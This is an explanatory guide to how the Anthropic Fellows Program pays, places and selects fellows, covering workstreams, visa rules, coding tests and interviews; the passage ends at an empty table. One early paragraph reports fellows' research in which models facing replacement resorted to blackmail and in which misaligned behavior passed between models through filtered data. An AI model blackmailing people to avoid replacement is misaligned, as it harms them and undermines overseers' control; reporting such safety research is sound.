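# How the Anthropic Fellows Program selects its fellows

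## What the program is and who runs its admissions

The Anthropic Fellows Program offers engineers and researchers about four months of paid, full-time research guided by staff at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Most of the research is empirical work on AI safety, in which fellows run experiments on AI models to find or reduce harmful behavior. Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Several cohorts, or groups of fellows who start at about the same time, now begin each year. In its announcement for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic said the program had had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

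Anthropic has changed the program's terms from round to round, so a figure for pay or length applies only to the round in which Anthropic published it. Several of the older job postings survive only as copies on job boards. The pilot announcement is still online with its original terms, but in July 2026 Anthropic added a note at the top directing readers to the newer announcement.

### What fellows do

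Each project has a mentor, an Anthropic researcher who proposes and supervises the work. Mentors pitch their ideas to the new fellows, who choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. Because this happens after admission, candidates apply to the program, or now to one of its subject tracks, rather than to a particular mentor. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic asked admitted fellows to keep several hours free that month for matching, even if they planned to start full-time later.

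Finished projects show the kind of work fellows do. In a project on "subliminal learning," fellows had a "teacher" model that liked owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to like owls too. Misaligned behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered, but only when the two models shared the same base model. In another project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails on their own. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. In a security project, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws.

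In the pilot, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. It now aims for a public output "like a paper", and by its own count more than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Fellows work mostly with open-source models and paid APIs for commercial models, both of which are available to outsiders. The pilot required all projects to use such tools, but by November 2026 Anthropic had softened this to "primarily".

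### What fellows receive

Fellows get a weekly stipend, a mentor's time, a place in a shared workspace and money for computing power. In the pilot, the cohort shared a budget of about 10,000 USD per fellow per month, which it could spend on computing or on data from human participants. Anthropic now puts the budget for computing alone at about 15,000 USD a month. Fellows in the pilot also had weekly research meetings and a group chat with the mentors.

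Fellows are not Anthropic employees, as Anthropic said in the pilot announcement. The US posting for the August 2025 round named a third-party "talent partner" as the employer, and benefits in that round included medical, dental and vision insurance and a 401(k) retirement plan. Pilot fellows did not work from Anthropic's offices, though those in the San Francisco Bay Area or London could use shared workspaces and visit the company regularly. Anthropic did not guarantee full-time offers, but said strong work might show that a fellow would fit in at the company. Its postings also include its standard policies for full-time staff, including a minimum level of education and help with visas, under a notice that they do not apply to fellows.

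The stipend was 2,100 USD a week in the pilot and in the August 2025 round. For the round with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic raised it to 3,850 USD for a 40-hour week, or 2,310 pounds in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. In June 2026, the technology-jobs site Built In calculated that this comes to a little more than 65,000 USD over four months (*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*).

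The newest stipend is higher, but it can be confirmed for only one track. A posting for the Anthropic Institute workstream, which covers economics and policy, offers 4,615 USD a week, or about 78,000 USD over 17 weeks, to fellows who start in January 2027. A job board carried the posting on November 28, 2026. The dollar stipend rose by a fifth, while the British and Canadian stipends rose by about half, to 3,440 pounds and 6,470 Canadian dollars.

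The increase probably extends to the safety fellows, though the current announcement refers readers to the job posting for the amount. When Anthropic (2026) advertised for safety fellows in March, a job board listed the pay as 15,400 USD a month, or four weeks at 3,850 USD a week. The monthly figure was the same when Anthropic (2026) advertised the Institute workstream in May. Because the two tracks paid the same before the increase, a general raise is more likely than a special rate for economists. The last confirmed figure for safety fellows is still 3,850 USD a week, and applicants can check the live posting for the current amount.

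### From a pilot to five workstreams

The program grew out of informal collaborations between Anthropic researchers and people outside the company, who had completed about a dozen projects together in the year before December 2024. Many of these projects appeared at leading conferences. Anthropic concluded that it could speed up its safety work by supporting technically strong people as they began safety research, whatever their previous experience. It named 14 potential mentors for the six-month pilot, about one for each fellow it planned to admit.

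For the August 2025 round, Anthropic cut the initial term to about two months, with a possible extension of another four if the collaboration was going well. Fellows could still stay for up to six months, but most of that time depended on how the collaboration went, so selection in effect continued during the program. Since the next round, the standard term has been four months, again with a possible extension.

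The size of the later cohorts can only be estimated. If the pilot filled its 10 to 15 places, at least 185 fellows came after it. The known postings give four later start dates up to the end of September 2026: October 2025, and May, July and September 2026. Even if one or two start dates are missing from those postings, the average later cohort would still have to be more than twice the size of the pilot.

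The program's subject matter has also widened. At first every project concerned AI safety, in areas such as scalable oversight (supervising models that surpass people at a task), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and the possible welfare of AI systems. In the January 2026 round, Anthropic made its first addition, a separate posting for AI security with the same pay and interview outline. For the April 2026 round, it announced that it was expanding the program "across teams", citing the success of the safety fellowship. It called the subject tracks workstreams and expected the skills they need to overlap considerably, which is relevant to how it assesses applicants who prefer a particular track.

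There are now five. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, listed them for its students in September:

- AI Safety
- AI Security
- ML Systems & Performance, where ML stands for machine learning
- Reinforcement Learning
- The Anthropic Institute, which in April still had the name Economics & Societal Impacts

Two of these, systems and performance and reinforcement learning, are not safety tracks in the ordinary sense. Work on systems and performance makes models faster and cheaper to train and run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, though safety researchers also use and study it. Anthropic's description of the program has changed to match. In March 2026 it still gave the purpose as accelerating AI safety research and fostering research talent.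 By November it gave the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", and that sentence did not mention safety. The announcement on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog still has "for AI safety research" in its title. Someone who has read only the blog may not realize that some fellows work on making models better at their tasks, and anyone who wants to do only safety work needs to choose a workstream carefully.

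Several other programs have similar names. Claude Corps, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 (*Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026), places 1,000 people early in their careers in American nonprofits for a year. *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, posted in October 2026, advertises a separate four-month fellowship in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Anthropic asks for a doctorate or equivalent research experience and pays 100,000 to 167,000 USD for the four months. The Anthropic Residency is the most similar program. Anthropic opened applications for it in November 2026, describing it as an adaptation of the Fellows Program for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. Placements last six weeks to six months and pay at a rate of 350,000 to 500,000 USD a year. The Fellows Program's stipend of 4,615 USD a week is equivalent to about 240,000 USD a year.

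### Deadlines and rolling review

| Application deadline | Start of cohort | Length | Weekly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | March 2025 | Six months | 2,100 USD |
| August 17, 2025 | October 2025 | Two months, with a possible four more | 2,100 USD |
| January 12, 2026 | May 2026 | Four months, with possible extension | 3,850 USD |
| April 26, 2026 (May 3 for the Anthropic Institute workstream) | July 20, 2026 | Four months, with possible extension | 3,850 USD |
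| Rolling | Late September 2026 | Four months | 3,850 USD |
| October 18, 2026 | January 2027 | Four months, with possible extension | 4,615 USD (Anthropic Institute workstream) |

Under rolling review, assessors review applications as they arrive and make offers without waiting for the cohort's application deadline. Anthropic encouraged candidates for the pilot to apply before the deadline, since some places might be filled by then. Anyone who misses one cohort's deadline can still apply for the next. In March 2026, for instance, Anthropic had closed applications for the May cohort but was taking them for July "and beyond".

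Review is rolling, but candidates still face time limits once they are in the process. In the August 2025 round, Anthropic held interviews on a rolling basis until the deadline, then in fixed time slots on days it had chosen in advance. It also set a cut-off date for each stage and eliminated candidates who missed one. It made offers on a rolling basis, each with a date by which the person had to accept, and aimed to send the last by early October.

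Start dates are more flexible than deadlines. When Anthropic advertised the late September cohort, it said it could sometimes take fellows who needed a different start date, and asked them to note this in the application. It makes the same offer for January 2027, and reviews requests for a shorter stay case by case. The October 18 deadline may also have been flexible. On November 28, almost six weeks after the deadline, a job board's copy of the Institute posting still invited applications for the January cohort, although job boards do not always remove old text promptly.

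### Constellation and Anthropic

In its posting for the January 2026 round, Anthropic named Constellation its official recruiting partner for the program. Constellation is an organization in Berkeley, California, with a research center for people who work on AI safety. It manages the applications and interviews, so a candidate may deal mainly with Constellation's staff until the final conversation with an Anthropic researcher.

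Anthropic runs the safety and security workstreams in partnership with Constellation, which supports those fellows after admission and provides the shared workspace in Berkeley. Anthropic supports fellows in the other three workstreams directly. The split follows Constellation's focus on safety. Constellation also runs its own fellowship, Astra, a fully funded five-month program at the Berkeley center with mentors, research management and career support. Astra and the Anthropic program draw on much the same pool of people but require separate applications.

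The arrangement may be changing for at least one track. Postings from the spring and summer of 2026 sent applicants to a separate link. In the Institute posting for January 2027, Anthropic asks people to apply at the bottom of the page and lists the shared workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley. Anthropic may now collect applications for this workstream directly, though the new application method alone does not show who reads them.

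Anthropic warns applicants about impostors and says that its recruiters write only from anthropic.com addresses, but that recruiting agencies it has vetted may also act on its behalf. A message from Constellation about a Fellows application can therefore be genuine. Anthropic also states that its recruiters never ask for money or bank details before the first day, so a message that does is not genuine.

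## Who may apply

Anthropic sets four firm conditions for fellows:

- the legal right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada
- presence in that same country during the program
- full-time availability, which means 40 hours a week for four months
- fluent Python, the programming language that most AI researchers use

The first three conditions come from Anthropic's posting for Anthropic Institute fellows who start in January 2027. The Python condition comes from the safety posting of March 2026, which lists only two items under "Candidates must be": fluent in Python and available full-time for four months. The other items are less strict and include a strong technical background, the ability to implement ideas quickly, and interest in a full-time job at Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification, but this does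 not exempt them from work authorization laws.

The Python requirement has become stricter over time. For the pilot, Anthropic listed strong Python skills as one sign that someone "may be a good fit". In the August 2025 round, it asked for people "comfortable programming in Python". By September 2026, USC Viterbi was telling its students that strong Python was the main technical requirement. Candidates also have to pass a timed programming test, so someone who is still learning the language is unlikely to advance.

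The time commitment is somewhat flexible. Pilot fellows could take courses or have other obligations if they still spent 40 hours a week on research. In the August 2025 round, Anthropic wanted fellows to stay at least two months and ideally six. For the July 2026 safety cohort, it set the length at four months but told people who could not stay that long to apply anyway and explain their constraints, which it would consider case by case. It has kept that offer for January 2027, along with the flexible start dates. Candidates can therefore request a shorter stay in their application, but they may not get it.

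### How the location rule changed

In December 2024, Anthropic asked for US or UK work authorization and the ability to work full-time from Berkeley or London. People without authorization could still apply if they could get it before the program started, and Anthropic said it might accept fellows in other locations case by case.

Anthropic added Canada in the August 2025 round. It then wanted people who "have or can obtain" work authorization in one of the three countries. Fellows in Canada could work remotely, while the others had to be able to work from Berkeley or London. Anthropic no longer offered the case-by-case exception for other countries.

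For the round with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic turned these preferences into requirements. Fellows "must" have work authorization and be located in the country that granted it. Anthropic also stated for the first time that it could not sponsor visas for fellows, who need to "have or independently obtain" full-time work authorization. But fellows could now work remotely in any of the three countries. Anthropic asks candidates how much time they could spend in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit the shared workspaces.

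The wording has barely changed since. The condition applies to taking part in the program, so a person whose permit is still pending can apply. Anthropic no longer suggests that it will help to get the permit. The location requirement in the January 2027 Institute posting still names only the US, the UK and Canada, but Anthropic also quotes the stipend there in euros (4,110 a week), which none of the three countries uses. The figure may come from a shared template.

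### Permits that need no sponsor

Citizens and permanent residents of each of the three countries can work in that country without a permit. Everyone else needs a permit that does not depend on a sponsoring employer, and most such permits are for recent graduates. The rules below date from late 2025. Governments revise them often, so applicants should check the official page before relying on them.

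All of them share a difficulty, which is that a fellow receives a stipend and is not an Anthropic employee. In the August 2025 round, the third-party talent partner employed the US fellows, and Anthropic mentioned an "employer of record", a company that employs someone on paper and runs the payroll while another organization directs the work. For the January 2026 round, Anthropic promised benefits that vary by country but did not name an employer. It is worth asking who the legal employer would be, because for one US permit the answer could decide whether a candidate can take part.

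**United States.** Foreign students on an F-1 visa can apply for optional practical training (OPT), which allows up to 12 months of work in their field after they finish a degree. They don't need a job offer to apply or to receive the work permit. The US Student and Exchange Visitor Program's 2010 guidance allows self-employment, contract work and unpaid positions of at least 20 hours a week. It doesn't specifically discuss research stipends, but a full-time fellowship in the student's own field easily fits the kinds of work it allows.

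The 24-month extension for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics requires a genuine employer that uses E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work, and signs a formal training plan. That employer must also provide the training, so it is not clear that the arrangement qualifies if a talent partner employs the fellow but Anthropic's mentors do the training. A graduate on the extension should ask the university's international office about this before accepting a place.

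**United Kingdom.** The Graduate visa is for people who have completed a degree in the UK on a student visa. It lasts three years for people with a doctorate and two years for others, or 18 months if they apply on or after January 1, 2027. The High Potential Individual visa is for people who earned a degree within the past five years from one of a list of leading universities outside the UK. The government caps it at 8,000 applications a year. Holders of either visa can take most jobs or be self-employed, so a fellow's exact status matters less than it does in the US. The official text covers jobs and self-employment but doesn't mention stipends.

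**Canada.** Graduates of eligible Canadian institutions can get a post-graduation work permit for up to three years. This open permit lets them work for almost any employer. Under Canadian immigration guidance, payment for performing a service counts as wages, whatever the payer calls it, so full-time research on a stipend would probably count as ordinary work, which the permit covers. It is unclear from the guidance whether the same is true of a fellowship paid from abroad.

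### Three invented applicants

An Indian citizen who finishes a US master's degree in computer science in December 2026 and wants to start in January can use the first 12 months of practical training, and needs nothing from Anthropic to obtain it. The main risk is that approval comes too late. Students can file up to 90 days before they finish the degree, but they cannot start work until the government approves the application, which can take months. Someone who files late should ask for a later start. Four months of fellowship also use up a third of the 12 months. If Anthropic then offers a permanent job, its policy for employees applies, which does include visa sponsorship.

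A French engineer without a work permit has a harder time qualifying, because Anthropic will not sponsor a visa and working remotely from Paris would break the location rule. Before the August 2025 round, they could have asked for an exception. Now they have two realistic routes. The first is Britain's High Potential Individual visa, which would allow them to work from the London workspace if they graduated within the past five years from a university on the British list, which has included Université PSL in Paris. The second is Canada's working holiday program, which gives French citizens aged 18 to 35 an open work permit if they receive one of a limited number of invitations. They would then work remotely from Canada. A 40-year-old engineer who graduated more than five years ago qualifies for neither.

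Another program may suit that person better. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London, sponsors the J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Its stipend is much lower, at 1,250 USD a week. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort in September, so the next opportunity is the summer round.

The third applicant is a UK citizen who wants to work in Berkeley. This person is eligible for the program but cannot work there without separate US work authorization, such as a green card, a work permit through a spouse, or practical training after a US degree. Telling Anthropic that they are available to work from Berkeley does not give them that authorization. A British passport meets the work condition only for someone who stays in Britain, so without US authorization the fellow would work from London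 or from home. They may be able to make a short trip for meetings as a business visitor, but a four-month research placement does not qualify.

Workspaces vary by track. The Institute track's shared workspaces are in San Francisco, so its UK fellows would work remotely. Applicants who want to work alongside colleagues in person may want to check their track's workspace location.

### Employee rules on the same page

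Anthropic prints its staff policies below the section for fellows, and they contradict the rules above. It asks staff for at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, expects them to spend at least 25% of their time in an office, and writes "We do sponsor visas!", although it tells fellows that it cannot sponsor visas.

None of this applies to fellows, though Anthropic has not always made that clear. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced the staff policies with a notice that the expectations "regarding visas and location" did not apply. The first policy listed below it was the degree requirement, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that fellows needed a degree. In the posting for January 2027, Anthropic states that the policies "do NOT apply to the Fellows Program", which also covers the degree, field of study and years of experience. This is consistent with the August 2025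 posting, in which Anthropic told candidates they did not need formal education credentials.

Anthropic doesn't require a degree, but lacking one can still keep an applicant from getting a government permit, because the graduate permits described above all require it. A self-taught programmer with Canadian citizenship can apply to the program on equal terms, while an equally good programmer from Brazil may have no permit to apply for.

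### Anthropic's other research programs

Anthropic ran or advertised three other fixed-term research programs in 2026 that may suit people who do not fit the Fellows Program. Two require a much higher level of formal research training. Anthropic advertised the STEM Fellows Program for people who hold or are completing a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or have equivalent research experience. Its fellows worked on testing and improving Claude's abilities in their own fields. The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship has the same requirement in its own fields.

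| Program | Background required | Work authorization | Location | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows Program | Fluent Python; no degree | US, UK or Canada | Shared workspace, or remote within the three countries | Four months |
| STEM Fellows | Doctorate, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience | US | Anthropic's San Francisco office | June 15 to September 15, 2026 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | Doctorate, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience | US | San Francisco by default | January 12 to May 8, 2027 |
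| Residency | Leadership of ambitious technical work | Separate US and UK postings | San Francisco preferred, remote possible | Six weeks, three months or six months |

Both doctoral-level programs are closed to people who are authorized to work only in the UK or Canada. For the Conceptual Reasoning fellowship, Anthropic lists "existing" US authorization among the minimum qualifications but later says fellows may have it or obtain it independently, so an applicant with a pending permit may want to ask which applies. Fellows must also attend a week of orientation in San Francisco, and Anthropic considers remote work only in certain circumstances. Anthropic asks for everyday experience with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code, but does not list fluent Python, so a philosopher who cannot program would be better placed there than in the Fellows Program.

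Unlike the other two, the Residency emphasizes seniority rather than a doctorate. Anthropic does not require a background in machine learning and sets aside time for residents to study it. Remote placements are possible, especially shorter ones. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automatically extracted summary of the UK posting, lists experience leading ambitious technical work as a requirement and research publications only as an advantage. It describes the role as remote from London, so a senior engineer in Britain might not have to move.

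By December 2026 the application deadlines for all three had passed, the last of them on November 22.

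## The stages of selection

Anthropic says its selection process consists of an initial application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. It used this wording for the round with a January 2026 deadline and repeated it for the late September cohort. Neither posting gives the number of technical assessments, their length or the score needed to pass.

The most detailed outline of the stages comes from an email to candidates in the August 2025 round. An anonymous candidate who failed the first test quoted the email on September 16, 2025 in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), a page of candidates' reviews.

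| Stage | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Application and written references | Online form, with written answers from referees | Untimed |
| Online assessment | Programming task on the CodeSignal testing platform, taken alone | 90 minutes |
| Python exercise | Live on Google Meet, core Python only | 55 minutes |
| Language-model exercise | Live on Google Meet, in Colab (Google's online notebook for running code) | 55 minutes |
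| Research discussion | Live on Google Meet with an Anthropic researcher | 15 minutes |

Another anonymous candidate gave the 90-minute figure on the same page in January 2025. Together the four timed stages take 3 hours and 35 minutes. Two undated pages on the forum 1Point3Acres support the outline. *Anthropic Tech Phone Screen Coding Challenge Details for AI Safety Fellowship* mentions a 55-minute coding challenge, and *Anthropic Interview Experience* mentions a 55-minute exercise on prompting language models in Colab.

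The pilot's process seems to have been much longer. In February 2025 a pseudonymous candidate described its stages in *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025): a 90-minute online test, an hour of live coding, a 15-minute research brainstorm, a five-hour take-home assignment with a review, and a one-hour interview about culture. These add up to 8 hours and 45 minutes, though Anthropic rejected this candidate after the brainstorm. By September 2025 the email no longer listed the take-home or the culture interview.

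### The application and references

Applicants submit a resume, work samples, professional references and an explanation of why a research area interests them, Built In reported in June 2026. The London candidate received the online test about a month after applying, but another candidate reported that the whole process took three weeks.

Candidates disagree about when Anthropic or Constellation, which handles applications, contacts referees:

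- **February 2025:** The Fail. Learn. Repeat. blogger's referees received a request for written feedback around the time of the live coding interview. At the final stage they received a second request, for a call.
- **September 2025:** The London candidate had to forward a form to the referees. The email listed written references among the things assessors would consider before the live rounds.
- **March 2026:** An anonymous candidate on Glassdoor reported that a recruiter emailed the referees at the start and sent the online test only after the references "checked out".

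These accounts come from different rounds, so they probably reflect a changing process. The March 2026 order also matches Anthropic's description, which groups the reference check with the application. But the order may depend on the track. In the Anthropic Institute posting for January 2027, Anthropic lists an application, assessments and interviews, and says it may ask for references later. It makes sense for applicants to get their referees' agreement before they apply.

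The required number of references is less certain. One anonymous candidate, who interviewed in September 2025, wrote in April 2026 that the minimum was three (Glassdoor's *Fellowship Interview*, 2026). No other account gives a number. For comparison, MATS and Constellation's Astra fellowship each required two, according to yeedrag, a blogger who applied to several AI safety fellowships in 2025 but not to Anthropic's.

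### The online assessment

The London candidate said the online test was CodeSignal's "industrial coding framework". It consists of one programming project in four levels, and each level adds requirements to the code from the level before. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) gives the typical time and amount of code for each level. The last column below uses an invented example, a program for a library that lends tools. A "method" is a named operation the program can carry out.

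| Level | What the candidate adds | Typical time | Total code so far | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three or four simple methods | 10–15 minutes | 15–20 lines | Register a tool, lend it to a member, take it back |
| 2 | One or two methods that process data | 20–30 minutes | 30–45 lines | Rank the tools by how often members have borrowed them |
| 3 | Three to five methods that build on earlier ones | 30–60 minutes | 90–130 lines | Give loans a due date, and refuse new loans to members with an overdue tool |
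| 4 | One or two methods that fit the whole design | 30–60 minutes | 110–160 lines | Add waiting lists, so that a returned tool goes to the next member with nothing overdue |

Early design choices affect the work at later levels. A candidate who stores only the current borrower of each tool at level 1 has no loan history to count at level 2. At level 4, returning a tool has to start a new loan that obeys the overdue rule from level 3. If the candidate put that rule in the lending method, the new code can call the method, but code that changes the borrower directly would have to repeat the rule.

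CodeSignal excludes third-party libraries and complex algorithms from the test, and gives binary search, a fast way to find an item in a sorted list, as an example of an excluded algorithm. But in Glassdoor's *Summer Fellowship Interview* (2026), an anonymous candidate who took a four-level test in December 2025 listed binary search among the things to know. Either Anthropic's version differs a little from the 2021 specification, or the candidate chose a harder method than the task required.

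The 90-minute limit is tight. CodeSignal's typical times for the levels add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only someone who works at the fast end on every level will finish. CodeSignal designed the test for senior software developers and does not expect everyone to complete it. Anthropic has a reason to want a fast test, since *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, its 2024 announcement of the pilot, listed "coding speed" among the signs of research potential.

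The January 2025 candidate recalled being told by email that only completion, correctness and speed mattered, not clean code. That is true of the scoring, which is automatic. But CodeSignal warns that inefficient designs take a lot of time to rework at level 3 and may make level 4 almost impossible to finish in time, so some tidiness helps. Familiarity with the test may also help. The Fail. Learn. Repeat. blogger finished with two minutes left in early 2025 and in about 35 minutes on a second attempt later that year, but thought the first attempt might just have been a bad day.

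#### Whether a passing score is enough

Reaching the stated score does not guarantee the next round. In November 2025, an anonymous candidate on Glassdoor reported missing the last level by a single test case and not advancing, despite scoring above what "they said was required". The March 2026 candidate solved three of the four levels and was also rejected.

The likely explanation is that the stated score was only a minimum. The September 2025 email promised a "holistic assessment" of the application, the CodeSignal result and the references. Neither candidate reported receiving a reason, so a weak reference or strong competition could also explain the outcome.

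The test may also have grown from four levels to six. In *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026*, the interview coach Sundeep Teki (writing as deepsunai, 2026) reported that three clients had met six levels. He was describing Anthropic's screening in general, not the fellowship's, and he sells preparation for it. The March 2026 fellowship candidate still described four questions. Older accounts may be out of date, so the instructions in an applicant's own invitation are the better guide.

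### The live exercises

The first live exercise tests core Python, without machine learning or libraries. No detailed account of the current version is public. In the pilot, the Fail. Learn. Repeat. blogger solved one problem comparable to a medium one on LeetCode, an interview-practice site, and found it easier than a typical interview at a large technology company.

The second tests whether a candidate can work with language models in code. An anonymous candidate, probably from autumn 2025, described it in *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience* on Exponent, a commercial interview-preparation site. The candidate had to complete two unfinished functions in a notebook of 20 to 30 lines of Python so that the program processed a model's output correctly. Candidates were told beforehand to test the notebook and its graphics processor so that setup would not take up interview time. This candidate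 was "explicitly not allowed" to use a language model for help.

Accounts also differ on how many rounds follow the online test. According to the September 2025 email, there would be three. The candidate who reported needing three references interviewed that same month but described four or five rounds, all in person. The email is better evidence because the London candidate quoted it at the time, while the other account appeared about six months later.

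A take-home assignment may have returned in 2026. PulseAugur's *Anthropic Fellowship applicants seek interview process insights* quotes the start of a Reddit post in which an applicant for the July 20 cohort asks whether anyone has received one. The applicant asks about online assessment scores separately, so the take-home is probably a different test. Only certain tracks could be using it, since Anthropic tells applicants that some workstreams "may include unique assessment steps".

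### The research discussion

In the research discussion, a candidate spends about 15 minutes thinking aloud about an open question with an Anthropic researcher. The discussion makes up only 7% of the timed assessment in the September 2025 outline, and the rest is programming. Assessors must therefore learn about a candidate's research mostly from the application and references.

Applicants can still be rejected after the discussion. The Fail. Learn. Repeat. blogger had passed both coding tests before speaking with Anthropic's head of alignment, who asked two open-ended questions. Answering them required some experience of how language models behave and some imagination, but no inside knowledge. The blogger got stuck on the first question and sat in silence for about three minutes, but thought of plenty of ideas on a walk afterwards. About an hour after the call, the referees received an automatic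 message that no further conversation was necessary.

The Exponent candidate spoke with a potential mentor, who asked a broad question about keeping an AI model to its intended objectives. The interviewer gave almost no feedback, so the candidate could not tell whether to continue with an idea or try another. An email had said there was no right or wrong answer. Preparing to offer several ideas aloud, without waiting for the interviewer to react, would probably have helped both candidates. The Exponent candidate had this conversation before the Colab exercise, so it is not always the last stage.

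### Candidates' use of AI

Until July 2025, Anthropic barred applicants from using AI at any stage. It then replaced the ban with rules for each stage (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) applies to candidates for all roles, and the fellowship postings refer applicants to the company's guidance on AI use.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Written application | Write the first draft alone, then use AI to improve it |
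| Take-home assessments | No AI unless the instructions allow it |
| Preparation for interviews | AI allowed for research and practice |
| Live interviews | No AI unless the interviewer allows it |

Applicants may ask Claude how to describe a past project more clearly, but may not ask it to write their answers or invent experience. The ban the Exponent candidate reported is therefore the normal rule for live interviews.

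The ban on AI in coding tests is practical, since a 90-minute task of ordinary programming would reveal little about a candidate who could hand it to a model. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result on a two-hour test for Anthropic's performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic allows AI in that test, so Hume had to redesign it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

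Enforcement is harder to judge. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Framework*, a sales document, lists randomized tasks and plagiarism checks. Teki asserts that AI use in Anthropic's screening is detectable but gives no evidence. The live Python exercise is probably a second check, because an interviewer can watch the candidate write code.

Anthropic uses Claude to draft interview questions and transcribe interviews, among other tasks, but says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions. Anthropic does not say whether the same limit applies to Constellation.

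### Workstream preferences and mentor matching

In March 2026, Anthropic told applicants to apply to either the safety or the security program, but not both. When it added more workstreams, it began to consider each candidate for all of them by default. The form asks for preferences because some tracks have extra assessment steps. Applicants who want to do only safety work should say so on it.

In its reinforcement learning posting for the late September cohort, Anthropic wrote that all applicants used the same portal, but that it was working to separate safety and security applications from those for "capabilities focused projects". The Institute track already has its own application for January 2027. Applicants interested in both safety and reinforcement learning may need to check whether one form still covers both.

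Anthropic matches fellows with mentors only after admission. MATS applicants instead apply to particular research groups, called streams, and each stream ranks its own applicants. A MATS applicant can therefore lose a place because one mentor wanted a different background. Anthropic's approach makes this less likely, but fellows accept their places before knowing which projects will be available.

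yeedrag raised this objection to another program with the same order, the London AI Safety Research Labs, calling it risky for anyone with a clear research agenda. The lists of potential mentors reduce the uncertainty somewhat. The March 2026 safety posting named 15 and the reinforcement learning posting named seven, so applicants can read those researchers' recent papers before they apply. The postings do not explain what happens when several fellows want the same project.

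### What the coding test predicts

Anthropic has published no data on whether its tests identify the people who do well as fellows. The closest evidence is an analysis of data from MATS, a different program that has used the same kind of CodeSignal test (MATS, 2026). The analysis is dated May 10, 2026, has no named author, and is on a general web host instead of MATS's own site. Someone working with MATS probably wrote it, because it uses application records and mentors' private ratings, but the publisher is unconfirmed.

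The analysis found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores may predict admission partly because people who see them can use them to decide whom to admit. Among those admitted, the correlation between CodeSignal scores and mentors' later ratings was about zero. The pattern appeared in three cohorts, and the analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

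The test may still be useful despite this result. Mentors rate only the people who get in, and most of them probably scored fairly well. If nearly everyone admitted had between 480 and 600 out of 600, their ratings could not show how someone with 250 would have done. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using small differences between good scores than against rejecting applicants with very low ones. The ratings are also imprecise, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all of them.

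yeedrag, who scored 600 out of 600 and did not get into MATS, gave a similar picture in December 2025. By this account the average applicant scored 540, most people with full marks were rejected, and some got in with 500 or even 480. The rejections are weak evidence, because a program that admits fewer than one applicant in ten will turn away most of its top scorers even if it values the test. The admissions at 480 and 500 are more informative. They suggest that some MATS mentors were willing to overlook a below-average score.

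More favorable evidence comes from people with a stake in the tests. CodeSignal reports that after one client adopted the test, the share of its final-round candidates who received offers rose by 45% in relative terms. This measures hiring decisions rather than later work, and the scores also predicted hiring decisions at MATS. Hume does discuss later work, writing that the performance engineering test "proved predictive" and that several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study. But Hume gives examples rather than a correlation, and that test was longer and more like the job than the CodeSignal format.

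Other parts of an application also had limited predictive value at MATS. Together, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. References from AI safety organizations had the strongest link to admission of any type of reference, but only a modest link to later ratings. Other information in the application accounted for most of that modest link.

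MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. The first screening passed 1,991 of them, 804 reached the stage where streams review applicants, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In the empirical track, which most resembles Anthropic's program, 107 of 1,683 applicants (6.4%) received offers. Anthropic gives no comparable figures in its announcement or postings, and the MATS rate is a poor estimate of Anthropic's because the stipends, places and applicants differ. MATS applicants who had applied before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they passed the early stages at a higher rate.

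## Openness to newcomers and the backgrounds of admitted fellows

Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. But its lists of what it looks for suggest that experience helps, and the few fellows whose backgrounds are public had more experience than the program requires.

### What Anthropic looks for

When Anthropic announced the pilot in December 2024, it said the program was mainly for mid-career technical professionals moving into AI safety, though it was open to people of any background or career stage. Anthropic was "just as interested" in people new to AI safety if they had exceptional technical ability and a real commitment to safe AI. It still expected them to have a strong record in some technical field.

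Anthropic kept the same combination in the postings with a January 2026 deadline. In the safety posting, it offered places to promising people "regardless of previous experience", then listed what strong candidates "may also have". The security posting had its own list.

| Round | What Anthropic said was unnecessary | What it listed as a strength |
|---|---|---|
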